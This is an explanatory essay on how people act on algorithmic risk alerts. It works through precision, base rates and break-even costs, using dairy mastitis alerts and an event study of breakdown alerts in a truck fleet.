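# How technicians respond to algorithmic risk alerts, and when accurate predictions lead to action

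## What an alert tells a technician, and when acting on it pays

An algorithmic risk alert is a message that software sends to a person when the estimated risk of a bad event passes a set threshold. Truck mechanics get alerts about vehicles likely to break down, nurses about patients who may be getting worse, air traffic controllers about aircraft on converging paths, and caseworkers about children who may be in danger. The software usually does nothing more, so a person has to decide whether to inspect the truck or examine the patient. That person has other work waiting and often has information about the case that the software doesn't have. How much good an alert does therefore depends on how people respond to it as well as on how accurate the prediction is.

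### From prediction to outcome

A predictor, which may be a machine-learning model or a one-line rule, estimates a case's risk from data. An estimate above a set threshold triggers an alert. Someone then has to notice the alert, judge whether it is right, decide what to do, and do it. The alert changes the outcome only if that action works.

Losses along this chain multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics notice 90% of the correct alerts, believe 80% of those they notice, act on 70% of those they believe, and succeed in preventing the failure 60% of the time. They then prevent about 30% of the failures that the software predicted. If the software predicted 80% of all failures, they prevent about 24% of failures across the fleet. Even a good predictor can therefore lead to little change. The review *Precision Livestock Farming* makes the same point about farms, where a sensor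 system that does not act by itself can affect animals' health only through what the farmer does. For decisions about people, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that introducing a predictor is a policy change, and that institutions should judge it against how they made those decisions before.

### How often an alert is right

The true positive rate is the share of bad events that an alert preceded. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that triggered an alert. Medical and veterinary papers call the true positive rate sensitivity, and report one minus the false positive rate as specificity. Lowering the alert threshold raises both rates, so a single predictor can have many pairs of rates. The ROC curve plots these pairs, and the area under it, the AUC, is the chance that the predictor ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one.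 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking.

None of these measures answers the question a technician has on receiving an alert, which is whether this one is real. That depends on precision, the share of alerts that correspond to a real bad event, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the bad event happens among all cases, alerted or not. Write b for the base rate, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. A fraction b × T of all cases are bad and set off an alert; a fraction (1 − b) × F are harmless and set one off anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

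precision = (b × T) / (b × T + (1 − b) × F).

Suppose a predictor with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% monitors 10,000 machines, 1% of which will fail this month. It will flag 80 of the 100 machines that will fail and 495 of the other 9,900. A mechanic who inspects all 575 flagged machines will find 80 real failures, a precision of 14%.

This is a good predictor. If its risk scores for good and bad machines follow two bell curves of equal spread, its detection and false positive rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.96. A machine's estimated risk of failure rises from 1% to 14% after an alert and falls to 0.2% without one. Most alerts are still false because harmless machines outnumber the others 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. Catching every failure would raise precision, the share of alerts that are correct,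 only to 17%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 24%.

The same arithmetic applies to published systems. Sani, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Application of precision livestock farming*, reviewed 151 sensor systems for dairy cows, 52 of them for mastitis, an inflammation of the udder that usually comes from infection. The system with the best combined performance had a true positive rate of 82% to 95% and a false positive rate of 5% to 7%. At a base rate of 1%, between 11% and 16% of its alerts would be real. Another system detected only 38% to 53% of cases but had a false positive rate of 0.2%. At the same base rate, roughly two thirds or more of its alerts would be real. These rates alone are not enough to determine which system a farmer should prefer. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* recommends that developers report how many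 alerts to expect at the real frequency of disease, alongside sensitivity and specificity.

Sometimes an alert carries no useful information. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects of mineral and protein/energy supplements fed to grazing beef heifers* looked back at a commercial monitoring system used on 60 heifers. The system had issued 146 health alerts on 34 heifers, but only three of those heifers needed treatment, all for foot rot. Staff found foot rot in nine other heifers that had triggered no alert. Counted by animal, the true positive rate was 25% and the false positive rate 65%, so a heifer without an alert was more likely to need treatment (9 of 26) than a heifer with one (3 of 34). Sixty heifers are too few to condemn the system, but the evidence from that herd supported ignoring its alerts there.

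### The break-even rule

Even a precise alert may not be worth acting on, and a very imprecise one may be. Let p be the risk that the machine fails, L the cost of a failure, C the cost of acting, and e the effectiveness of the action, meaning the share of failures it prevents. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting costs C, plus p × (1 − e) × L for the failures that happen anyway. Acting is cheaper when

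p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even risk. Suppose a roadside failure costs $5,000, an inspection and repair costs $400, and the repair prevents 80% of failures. The break-even risk is then 10%, so the mechanic in the example above, whose alerts are right 14% of the time, should act on them even though most are false. If the repair prevents only half of failures, the break-even risk rises to 16% and the mechanic should not act on them. The same is true in a busier workshop where the repair still prevents 80% of failures but delays to other jobs raise the cost of each inspection and repair to $700, because the break-even risk is then 17.5%.

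Weather forecasters have long used a version of this rule. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a user who pays C whenever a warning sounds and loses L whenever an event arrives without one; protection always works. Following the warnings costs less than never acting only if

T / F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − b) / b], where r = C / L.

Rearranged, this condition requires precision to exceed r, which is the break-even risk with e set to 1. Stephenson's example is a hazard like freezing days, which occur one day in 30 and cost ten times as much as protecting against them. The true positive rate then has to be more than 3.2 times the false positive rate. If such days occurred once in 1,000, it would have to be more than 111 times as high, so warnings of very rare events have to be issued sparingly. For the forecasting system in the example,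 the threshold with the lowest expected loss has a false positive rate of 8%, and a user who chooses it has to accept that about five in six warnings will be false. A user who worries more about occasionally running up ruinous losses than about the average loss should accept even more false warnings, up to a false positive rate of 23% in the same example.

A predictor supplies only p. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use two decisions about rain to distinguish predicting an event from knowing what an action does. A forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, which can't be learned from a forecast. Most alerts fall between these two cases, because a mechanic usually has reasonable grounds to think a repair helps but doesn't know how much.

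The costs also have to come from outside the alert. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use "judgment" to mean working out what each action is worth in each state of the world. A bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent will refuse it. A bank that is unsure also has to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and by paying a thief. In their radiology example, software reports that a mass in the liver has a 33.3% chance of being malignant, and somebody still has to weigh the benefit of a biopsy if the mass is malignant against its cost if it is not. The paper assumes that only humans can do this. That is disputable, but the rule can't be applied without the costs, whoever supplies them.

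The response rate is the share of alerts followed by the action they call for. A low rate does not by itself prove that anyone is making a mistake. Costs and effectiveness may put the break-even risk above the precision of the alerts. Precision is also an average, and a technician with private information can often tell which alerts carry more risk than others. Suppose alerts are right 14% of the time and the break-even risk is 10%, so that acting on all of them is better than ignoring all of them. A mechanic knows that 64% of the alerted machines were overhauled last week and have a 5% risk, while the rest have a 30% risk. The best response rate is then 36%, but an observer who sees only the alerts and the repairs would count the other 64% of alerts as neglected.

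Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work out how a person should combine an alert with their own evidence. In their model, the person takes a noisy reading of the situation and acts if it exceeds a cut-off. An alert should lower the cut-off, so that weaker evidence is enough, and the absence of an alert should raise it. The gap between the two cut-offs should depend only on the alert's true and false positive rates, not on the costs of error or the person's own skill. The costs and the base rate do shift both cut-offs together.

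In their worked example, a person and an alert system are equally good at telling signal from noise, and a missed event is twice as bad as a false alarm. A reading of zero favours neither signal nor noise. Without the system, the person should act on any reading above −0.69. With it, the cut-off drops to −1.32 after an alert, which is lower than the reading from a typical harmless case, and rises to 0.31 when there is no alert. A person who follows this rule perfectly still overrides about a fifth of false alerts and 3% of true ones.

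The model also shows when ignoring or obeying alerts becomes an error. If the alert is much less sensitive than the person, it adds almost nothing even when used perfectly, and a person who trusts it too much does worse than they would alone. If the alert is much more sensitive, too little trust makes the combined result worse than the alert's own. Combining the two helps most when they are about equally sensitive, but the gain is modest. Two detectors that each have a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.3 together. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person's evidence is unrelated to the alert's errors, which is optimistic, since a mechanic and a sensor may both rely on the same gauge. The laboratory experiments they review mostly found that people move their cut-offs in the right direction, but not far enough.

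Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, not acting because none has sounded. A mechanic who skips a routine check because the dashboard is clear is relying on the system. In principle, compliance should depend on the precision of the alerts, and reliance on the share of silent cases that are harmless. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied the two quantities separately in an experiment. Compliance, measured by cut-offs and response times, did not depend on the share of silent cases that were harmless, but reliance did depend on precision, which it should not have. False alarms can therefore change what people do when no alert sounds, and a study that counts only responses to alerts will miss this.

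### Udder-infection alerts on farms with milking robots

A small Dutch study of mastitis alerts can be used to estimate most of these quantities at once. On an ordinary dairy farm, the person milking looks at the first squirts of milk and notices clots or a swollen udder. On a farm with a milking robot, nobody is there during milking, so the farmer depends on a list of alerts that the robot compiles from sensor readings such as the milk's electrical conductivity. The farmer then decides which cows on the list to check.

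*Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes the work, which the veterinary student Klaske Buma carried out on seven farms with automatic milking systems (AMS). Each farm was visited five times. At each visit, the farmer first explained what they had done about the alerts on that day's list. Milk from all four udder quarters of every cow on the list was then examined by eye for visible (clinical) mastitis and tested chemically for subclinical mastitis, which leaves the milk looking normal. Because every listed cow was examined, cows with mastitis that the farmers had not thought worth checking could be counted too.

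| | New alerts | Repeated alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical mastitis | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Subclinical mastitis | 47 | 81 | 128 |
| No mastitis | 150 | 104 | 254 |
| Total | 227 | 194 | 421 |

The alerts' precision was 9% for clinical mastitis, or 40% counting subclinical infection. Farmers had checked 15 of the 421 alerts, just under 4%. Ten of those 15 were clinical cases. Fifteen alerts picked at random would have contained one or two, so the farmers chose about seven times better than chance. But they left 29 of the 39 clinical cases, or 74%, undetected.

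The farmers said they checked a cow when her milk production had changed alarmingly, when a milking had failed, or when high conductivity coincided with flakes or clots on the milk filter. They said they didn't check when the filter was clean, when production was steady, when the cow had been on the list repeatedly, or when they had no time. Farmers inspect the filter by hand, and what they see on it is a good example of private information. They also had some basis for discounting repeated alerts, since 5% of those were clinical cases, compared with 13% of new alerts.

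It is harder to say whether the farmers should have checked more alerts. Of the 406 they left unchecked, 7% were clinical cases, so finding one more case would have taken about 14 more checks. Those checks were worthwhile if the break-even risk was below 7%, but nobody measured the costs needed to calculate that risk. Checking every alert would have meant checking about 12 cows a day on each farm. Checking only the new alerts would have roughly halved that, to six or seven, and caught at least 30 of the 39 cases, which looks better than what the farmers were doing.

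The benefit of acting on an alert is less clear. European rules require farmers to withhold visibly abnormal milk from delivery, so the missed cases mattered for that purpose. *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* does not establish how much they harmed the cows' health. Some infections clear up without treatment, and the farmers may have found others a few days later with the same chance of cure. Both L and e are therefore uncertain, and a more accurate sensor would not settle either.

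The study is small, as its author stressed. The seven farms were all around one village in the north of the Netherlands and used the same make of robot. The project took only motivated farmers, who may have been more attentive than most. The 67% success rate among checked alerts comes from 15 cases. The researchers examined only cows on the alert lists, so the 74% refers only to cases missed among those cows, and neither figure includes infections that set off no alert.

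Larger and later studies find a higher response rate, but the same gap between belief and action. *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020) followed 1,171 cows on four Kentucky farms for a year. Leg tags and neck collars set off an alert when a cow's activity, lying time or eating time fell at least 30% below her average for the previous ten days, producing 24,012 alerts. Farmers believed 55% of the alerts and doubted only 8%, but they checked the cow for just 21%, so open doubt explains little of the inaction. For about a third of all alerts, the farmer believed the alert but didn't check the cow. The share checked ranged from 2% to 45% across farms. Farmers were more likely to check during the working week and when the cow was in early lactation, and they grew more likely to ignore alerts altogether as the year went on. Farmers' opinions don't measure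 the alerts' precision, so we can't tell from these figures how many sick cows went unchecked.

Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection of clinical mastitis by automatic milking systems*, surveyed 47 Bavarian farmers with milking robots. 42% said they went to look at a newly flagged cow only after four or more consecutive warnings, in effect adding their own threshold to the robot's. But 57% agreed that they no longer checked cows that kept setting off alerts without visible signs of disease. Farmers thus treated repeated alerts both as a reason to check a cow and as a reason not to. The Dutch counts give more support to the second response, since new alerts were the more dangerous ones there, although the two studies defined repetition differently. Almost half of the Bavarian farmers thought there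 were too many false alarms, but 68% were satisfied with how the robots detected mastitis. The farmers were reporting their own behavior and had already volunteered for an earlier study of the same subject, so actual checking may well be rarer.

Little of the research on dairy sensors would help these farmers decide which alerts to act on. Of the 151 systems that Sani and colleagues reviewed, 91% only turn sensor readings into a detection. Three combine the readings with other information, such as the cost of treatment, and none recommends or carries out an action. Almost no published work quantifies what a farmer gains by responding to an alert.

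## Measuring the response with an event study: breakdown alerts in a truck fleet

A response rate doesn't measure how much an alert changed what people did. A dairy farmer who checks a cow after an alert may have done so because of clots on the milk filter, and would have checked without the alert. The response effect is how much the alert raises the probability of action. To estimate it, a researcher has to know how often people would have acted on the same cases without an alert.

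Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, did this for technicians who repair heavy-duty trucks. They used an event study, a regression that tracks behavior in the periods before and after an event, and extended it to a period before the alerts existed. Their January 2024 text is a working paper, and Harris (2025) still listed it as one in July 2025.

### The fleet and the alerts

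The trucks belong to an unnamed company that makes consumer goods and distributes them across the United States. Several hundred technicians maintain its vehicles. Each is typically responsible for 30 to 60 trucks and decides whether an engine needs repairs beyond scheduled maintenance.

The technicians have more data than they can read. A modern truck has up to several hundred sensors that together record about 4,000 measurements on a typical day. The onboard computer checks these readings against several thousand rules set at the factory and issues a fault code when a reading breaks a rule, for example when the air entering the turbocharger's compressor is unusually hot. A truck issues about ten codes a day, so a technician with 45 trucks would have some 450 codes and 180,000 measurements to look at daily. One truck-month in ten has more than 1,000 codes. The technicians say that an extremely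 high share of the codes are false alarms.

In March 2020 the company bought a prediction tool, which Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It uses the same measurements and fault codes, and sends an alert when it estimates that a component is likely to fail in a way that would stop the truck. Each alert belongs to a category. A management team, rather than the algorithm, labeled some categories high severity (such as engine overheating and cylinder head failure) and others medium (such as coolant leak).

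The tool generates every alert by applying a fixed rule to data that the technicians could already see, so an alert condenses that data without adding anything new about the truck. This makes the response harder to measure, because a technician may notice the same worrying fault codes and repair the truck without needing the alert. The fixed rule also helps, because a researcher who has the data and can reconstruct the rule can work out when an alert would have sounded in the years before the company bought the tool.

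The researchers had data for two separate periods. The first runs from September 2019 to March 2020, just before the tool arrived, and the second runs from March 2021 to November 2022, starting a year after it arrived. There is a gap because the company generally keeps no more than six months of sensor and fault data, though its software supplier managed to restore one older six-month snapshot. After cleaning, the first period contains 530 trucks and 4,406 truck-weeks (one truck over one week), and the second contains 693 trucks and 16,925 truck-weeks.

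### How well the alerts predicted breakdowns

In the later period, high-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns (the true positive rate) and occurred in 2.3% of truck-weeks without a breakdown (the false positive rate). Trucks broke down in about 1.7% of truck-weeks. At this base rate, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 14%, so a high-severity alert raised the estimated risk of a breakdown that week from 1.7% to 14%. The absence of a high-severity alert lowered the risk only to 1.4%, because nearly four in five breakdowns came without one.

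These figures probably understate how accurate the alerts were. When a technician repairs an alerted truck and prevents a breakdown, the alert counts as false, and the true positive rate omits a breakdown that the tool correctly predicted. Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after about 37% of high-severity alerts. If they had picked those trucks at random and every repair had worked, the 14 breakdowns per 100 alerts would all have come from the other 63 trucks, and an alerted truck left unrepaired would have had about a 22% risk of breaking down.

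To judge how much better the alerts could have been, Harris and Yellen trained their own breakdown predictor on the sensor data, fault codes and repair history. It reached an AUC of 0.778 on held-out data. High-severity alerts came close to matching this predictor's trade-off between true and false positive rates. Medium-severity alerts carried some information, but the predictor would have caught many more breakdowns at the same false positive rate.

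### What the regression compares

An event study lines cases up by the time since an event instead of by the calendar. If one truck has an alert in March and another in October, both weeks become week 0, and the researcher looks at how often technicians repaired the trucks in the weeks on either side. In its simplest form, the regression for the truck fleet is

Repair(i, t) = a + Σ β(k) × Alert(i, t − k) + truck(i) + week(t) + error(i, t),

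where the sum runs over k from −3 to 5. Repair(i, t) equals 1 if a technician did an elective engine repair on truck i in week t, and 0 otherwise. Alert(i, t − k) equals 1 if the truck had a high-severity alert k weeks before week t. With k = 0 the alert falls in the same week, with k = 2 it came two weeks ago, and with k = −2 it is still two weeks away. Econometricians call the terms for past alerts lags and those for future alerts leads. The researchers set β(−1) to zero, so each of the other coefficients measures how much likelier a repair was than in the week just before an alert.

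The term truck(i) gives each truck its own average repair rate. Suppose an old truck needs a repair in 20% of weeks and often sets off alerts, while a new truck needs one in 5% of weeks and rarely sets them off. If the two trucks were pooled, repairs would be more common in alert weeks even if technicians ignored every alert. The truck term removes permanent differences between trucks.

The term week(t) does the same for anything that affects the whole fleet at once. A heatwave may set off many alerts and also fill the workshops, while a holiday may leave the workshops empty. The week terms also absorb any difference in the average repair rate between the earlier and later periods. *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* (2025) describes a regression with these two sets of terms as the most common way to run an event study, and warns that it rests on strong assumptions.

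Neither term controls for a change in one truck's condition in a single week. If an engine starts to overheat on a Tuesday, the overheating sets off both an alert and a run of fault codes. A technician who repairs the truck on Wednesday may be responding to either.

The leads, which are the estimates for the weeks before an alert, offer a partial check. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, treats them as a kind of placebo test, because an alert can't cause a repair that happened two weeks earlier. If repairs were already becoming more frequent before the alerts, something else was causing the increase. However, *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains that leads can differ from zero even when nothing is wrong with the comparison, if the size of the effect varies across groups. A lead that is statistically indistinguishable from zero may also still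 be big enough to matter, so *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) advises researchers to look at how large the leads are and how wide their confidence intervals are.

For the trucks, even perfectly flat leads would not show that the alerts caused the repairs. A sudden fault produces its codes and its alert in the same week, with no earlier sign of trouble. Repairs would then jump in week 0 and the leads would be flat, even if no technician had opened an alert.

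*An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) suggests asking which hypothetical experiment an event study stands in for. The study might compare units that had the event with similar units that did not, which works if the timing of the event is as good as random among them. Or it might compare changes over time within each unit, which works if the units would have followed parallel trends without the event and did not react much in anticipation of it.

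Real alerts alone support neither comparison. The tool applies a fixed rule, so when one truck gets an alert, every truck with the same data gets it too. Parallel trends are implausible because a truck that has just set off an alert has usually just got worse. The only trucks with the same data as an alerted truck but no alert are those that ran before March 2020.

### Alerts for weeks in which the tool did not exist

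To find those trucks, Harris and Yellen trained a second model to predict the alerts. It combines many small decision trees and was trained on the later period's sensor and fault data. On data held back from training, it had an AUC of 0.977 for high-severity alerts and 0.942 for medium-severity ones. Alerts are much easier to predict than breakdowns because they follow a rule, while breakdowns depend partly on chance.

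The researchers then ran this model on the earlier period and marked the weeks in which an alert would have sounded. They set the cut-off so that imputed alerts in the later period were as frequent as the real ones. To compare like with like, they used imputed alerts in the later period as well, and only for truck-weeks not used to train the model. They estimated two values of each β(k) in the regression, one for each period.

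Before the tool existed, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair a truck in a week with an imputed alert than in the week before. No one had received an alert, so these repairs were responses to the underlying fault codes and measurements, or to whatever else the technicians noticed about the truck. After the tool arrived, the rise was 26.3 points. The response effect is the difference:

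26.3 − 8.3 = 18.0 percentage points.

The p-value for this difference, 0.00014, corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 27 points. The interval is wide because high-severity alerts are rare. If imputed alerts were about as common as real ones in both periods, the comparison uses roughly 110 to 130 alert weeks from each period. For medium-severity alerts, the response effect was 5.2 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 9.

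The response rate, meaning the share of high-severity alerts followed by a repair in the same week, was 36.6%. Technicians did a repair in 10.5% of all truck-weeks. By the study's estimate, about 18 of the 37 repairs per 100 high-severity alerts happened because of the alert, and the other 19 would have happened without it. The technicians were fairly responsive compared with the Kentucky dairy farmers, who checked 21% of the cows their sensors flagged, even though a repair takes much more work than looking at a cow.

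Reliance, meaning that technicians repair trucks less often when there is no alert, can't account for much of the 18 points. The regression compares alert weeks with other weeks, so fewer repairs in the other weeks would widen the gap even without more compliance with alerts. But about 97% of truck-weeks had no high-severity alert, and the overall repair rate only fell from 10.8% before the tool to 10.5% after it, so the repair rate in those weeks can hardly have fallen by more than a point or two.

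### What real alerts alone would have shown

Most organizations that want to know whether their staff respond to alerts have records only from when the alerts were running. Harris and Yellen estimated the response in the truck fleet as if they had only such records, using real alerts and data from the later period alone. Repairs rose by 19.7 points in the week of a high-severity alert and by 13.5 points in the week of a medium-severity one. A naive analyst would attribute the whole increase to the alerts.

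For medium-severity alerts, the naive figure of 13.5 points is more than twice the response effect of 5.2 points. The other 8.3 points reflect repairs that technicians would have done without the alerts.

For high-severity alerts, the naive figure of 19.7 points is close to the 18.0 points from the full comparison, but partly by luck. The full comparison uses imputed alerts, for which the rise was 26.3 points in the later period and 8.3 points in the earlier period, before the tool was introduced. Subtracting 8.3 from the 19.7 points for real alerts would leave only 11.4. That isn't a better estimate, because it mixes two measures, but it shows how much the result depends on how alerts are identified.

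The gap between 26.3 and 19.7 is odd, because errors in the imputed alerts ought to push the estimate down. Despite the model's AUC of 0.977, its precision is limited here too, because high-severity alerts occur in fewer than 3% of truck-weeks. If the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, about a third of the imputed alerts would fall in weeks without a real one. Including those weeks should dilute the rise in repairs. Harris and Yellen take the larger estimate as a sign that these errors don't matter much in practice. The gap could also be due to chance, since the two estimates come from different samples, or the model may mostly pick out trucks with unmistakable symptoms, which technicians are more inclined to repair.

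Errors in the imputed alerts that were equally common in both periods would shrink the response effect. Errors that were more common in the earlier period would inflate it, and nobody can check for these directly because there were no real alerts in that period to compare with. Suppose that imputed alerts picked out the right weeks only half as reliably before the tool as after it, and that repairs did not rise at all in the wrongly marked weeks. With the later period's reliability, the earlier rise would then have been 16.6 points, and the response effect would be 9.7 points instead of 18.0. If the vendor had kept retraining the tool, the rule that the model learned would have changed over time, but this worry is easier to dismiss. When the researchers let the model use the date as well as the truck data, its predictions of high-severity alerts did not improve.

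### Would the earlier response have persisted?

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the tool, repairs would still have risen by 8.3 points in weeks with alarming data. The company gave the tool to the entire fleet, so there were no trucks without it in 2021 and 2022 to test this assumption. A staged rollout, in which some workshops got the tool later than others, would have provided a comparison group.

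The pandemic makes the assumption less safe because it began as the earlier period ended and disrupted demand, staffing and the supply of parts. Repairs cost more in the later period, and the workshops were busier. If technicians who were short of parts saved them for the trucks in the worst condition, the rise in repairs would have grown even without the tool, and the estimate of 18.0 points is too high. If missing parts prevented even urgent repairs, the estimate is too low. The week terms in the regression don't correct for this because they remove only changes in how often technicians repair trucks in general, not changes in how strongly they react to bad signs.

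Other things could have changed over the same two years. Technicians may have become better at reading fault codes through ordinary experience. The later period has 163 more trucks, and the added trucks may differ from the rest. The earlier period also covers only autumn and winter, while the later one covers the whole year, and an overheating engine may prompt a quicker repair in July than in January. Restricting the later period to the same months would be a simple way to check whether the season matters.

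For the response effect to be zero, the rise in repairs would have had to more than triple without the alerts, from 8.3 to 26.3 points. If it had only doubled, the response effect would still be about 10 points. The pandemic and the other changes are more likely to have moved the estimate by several points than to have produced all of it. The medium-severity result gives this view limited support. If technicians had simply become much more sensitive to signs of trouble, repairs would probably have increased a lot for medium-severity patterns too, but the increase was only 5.2 points. The support is limited because medium-severity patterns are also weaker evidence of a coming breakdown.

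The leads can't test this assumption either, because they show whether repairs were rising in the weeks before an alert, not whether the reaction to alarming data was stable from one year to the next. Testing that would require data from several periods before the tool, and only one 21-week snapshot survives. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024), which examines a reform of criminal procedure in Uruguay, faces a similar difficulty and re-estimates the reform's effect at placebo dates when no reform took place. A researcher could adapt the idea to the truck fleet by pretending that the tool arrived at various points within the 81 weeks of the later period. If the reaction to alerts often shifted by 10 or 20 points between one stretch of months and the next, the 18-point estimate would be much less convincing. Technicians may still have been learning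 how far to trust the tool during those weeks, so some drift would be expected even if the original estimate were right.

A simple comparison of the two periods could not reliably detect this response. High-severity alerts occurred in fewer than 3% of truck-weeks, so a response effect of 18 points in those weeks adds only about half a point to the overall repair rate, which is about the size of the comparison's standard error. Harris and Yellen found no statistically significant change in the overall frequency of repairs, but this does not show that technicians ignored the tool. The event study can detect the response because it uses only the weeks with high-severity alerts.

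### Repairs that cause fault codes, and alerts that overlap

The researchers grouped their data by week, mainly because breakdowns are so rare that a predictor trained on daily data would have had too little to learn from. Weekly data don't show the order of events within a week. Suppose a technician starts a repair on Monday and disconnects the unit that transmits the truck's data, which sets off a fault code on Tuesday. The weekly records show the code and the repair together, so the technician seems to have responded to the code.

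Harris and Yellen found strong hints that this happens. When they trained a model to predict repairs, fault codes about the data connection were among the most useful inputs, although these codes indicate little about an engine's condition. The highest recorded levels of coolant and exhaust fluid were also suspiciously useful, probably because technicians top up these fluids during a repair. They therefore removed same-week codes about the data connection and all same-week sensor measurements from their models' inputs.

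Subtracting one period from the other gives some further protection against spurious alerts set off by repairs. If repairs set off such alerts equally often before and after March 2020, they affect the 8.3 and the 26.3 points equally and cancel out. The subtraction does not correct the 36.6% response rate or the naive 19.7 points, so either may include alerts that a repair caused. Both the alerts and the maintenance records include times as well as dates, so a daily version of the event study could count only the repairs that began after the alert.

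Reverse causation also affects the baseline. A truck repaired in one week is less likely to set off an alert in the next, so trucks that do set one off tend not to have been repaired the week before. Repairs therefore look rarer than usual in the week before an alert, which exaggerates the rise that follows. The same thing would have happened before the tool existed, so most of this bias should cancel out too.

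Repairs also complicate the later weeks of the event study. Some last for weeks and generate a series of work orders. The researchers counted each series as one event at its start and dropped the three weeks after every repair or breakdown. The estimates for the first three weeks after an alert therefore come only from trucks that had neither a repair nor a breakdown in the alert week. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* describes a more general version of this problem, in which different units contribute to each week's estimate, so a line on the graph may rise or fall because the mix of units has changed. For the trucks, adding up the weekly estimates would not give the total number of repairs that an alert caused. The same-week figure is the most reliable, but it leaves out technicians who read an alert, ordered a part and did the repair two weeks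 later, so the eventual response rate is probably higher than 36.6%.

Alerts can also overlap, because a truck can easily have two within the nine weeks that the regression covers. About 40% of truck-months in the later period had at least one alert of either severity. When alerts overlap, the regression adds their effects. If an alert raised repairs by 20 points in its own week and by 5 points in the following week, the regression would predict a rise of 25 points in the second week for a truck with alerts in two consecutive weeks. Technicians' responses may not add up this way. A technician who inspected the truck after the first alert and found nothing wrong may ignore the second, while another may start to worry only when the alert comes back. Bavarian dairy farmers reported both habits.

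*Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025), a guide to software for events that can happen more than once, illustrates the problem by estimating how the number of daily newspapers in American counties affects voter turnout. The number can change repeatedly, so an effect measured several elections after the first change also includes the effects of later changes. The software lets a researcher list the sequence of changes behind each estimate and see how much weight each change gets. A similar analysis of the truck fleet would separate first alerts from repeated ones. Without it, the 18 points are an average over both, and the response to a first alert could be considerably stronger or weaker.

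High- and medium-severity alerts can also arrive together. Harris and Yellen estimated the response to each kind in a separate regression, so a repair made in a week with both kinds of alert counts towards both estimates. The estimates of 18.0 and 5.2 points therefore can't be added to predict what a technician will do when a truck sets off both.

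## Whether ignoring the truck alerts was a mistake

The truck technicians responded to high-severity alerts, which predicted breakdowns well, but the fleet's overall repair rate barely changed. Breakdowns went from 1.4% of truck-weeks to 1.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. After 63% of high-severity alerts, technicians did not repair the truck that week. They may have missed much of the tool's potential benefit, or they may have had good reasons not to repair those trucks.

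### Why the totals hardly changed

Any effect on total breakdowns would have been small, because high-severity alerts added repairs in only about 0.5% of truck-weeks. Even if each of those trucks had a 22% risk of breaking down and every repair worked, the extra repairs would have prevented breakdowns in only 0.1% of truck-weeks. The comparison of the two periods can't detect an effect that small, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.7.

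Harris and Yellen also found that the average repair cost $128 more in labor and parts in the later period, a 20.6% rise that implies an increase from roughly $620 to $750. Workshops had 12% more open work orders per truck, so each repair was more likely to delay another one. Costs varied more between repairs, with the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widening from $471 to $585. These cost figures come from accounting records and are not very exact. For example, the company charges labor at an hourly rate that includes overhead, although the technicians earn a salary.

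Industry data are consistent with this. According to ATRI (2025), the trucking industry's research institute, carriers spent 14.9 cents per mile on repair and maintenance in 2019 and 19.6 cents in 2022. ATRI (2023) attributed the 12% rise in 2022 to parts shortages and higher pay for technicians. Spending per mile also rises when trucks need more repairs, so the increase may not come from higher prices alone. Spending has kept rising since the study ended, and Fleet Maintenance's *M&R cost per mile rose nearly 9% in 2025* puts it 45% above its 2019 level.

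### The break-even risk of a repair

Harris and Yellen don't directly compare the precision of the alerts with the cost of a repair, but their figures allow a rough calculation. People at the company told them that a breakdown costs about $5,000 to $10,000, including towing, a replacement truck, late deliveries and the risk of losing customers or drivers. For an average repair of $750, the break-even risk is then:

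| | Breakdown costs $5,000 | Breakdown costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair prevents every breakdown | 15% | 7.5% |
| Repair prevents 60% of breakdowns | 25% | 12.5% |

About 14% of high-severity alerts came in a week with a breakdown. At that risk, repairing every alerted truck would have roughly covered its cost if a breakdown cost $5,000 and every repair worked. If repairs often failed, repairing every truck would have lost money at $5,000 per breakdown and barely covered its cost at $10,000. Ignoring many of the alerts may therefore have been reasonable.

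However, the 14% leaves out the breakdowns that repairs prevented, and the average risk of an alerted truck left unrepaired may have been as high as 22%. At that risk, skipping a $750 repair would have led to an expected $1,100 in breakdown costs, even at the lower breakdown price. But the 22% may be too high, because a truck that breaks down on a Tuesday may set off an alert as it fails, and in weekly data that alert looks like a correct prediction.

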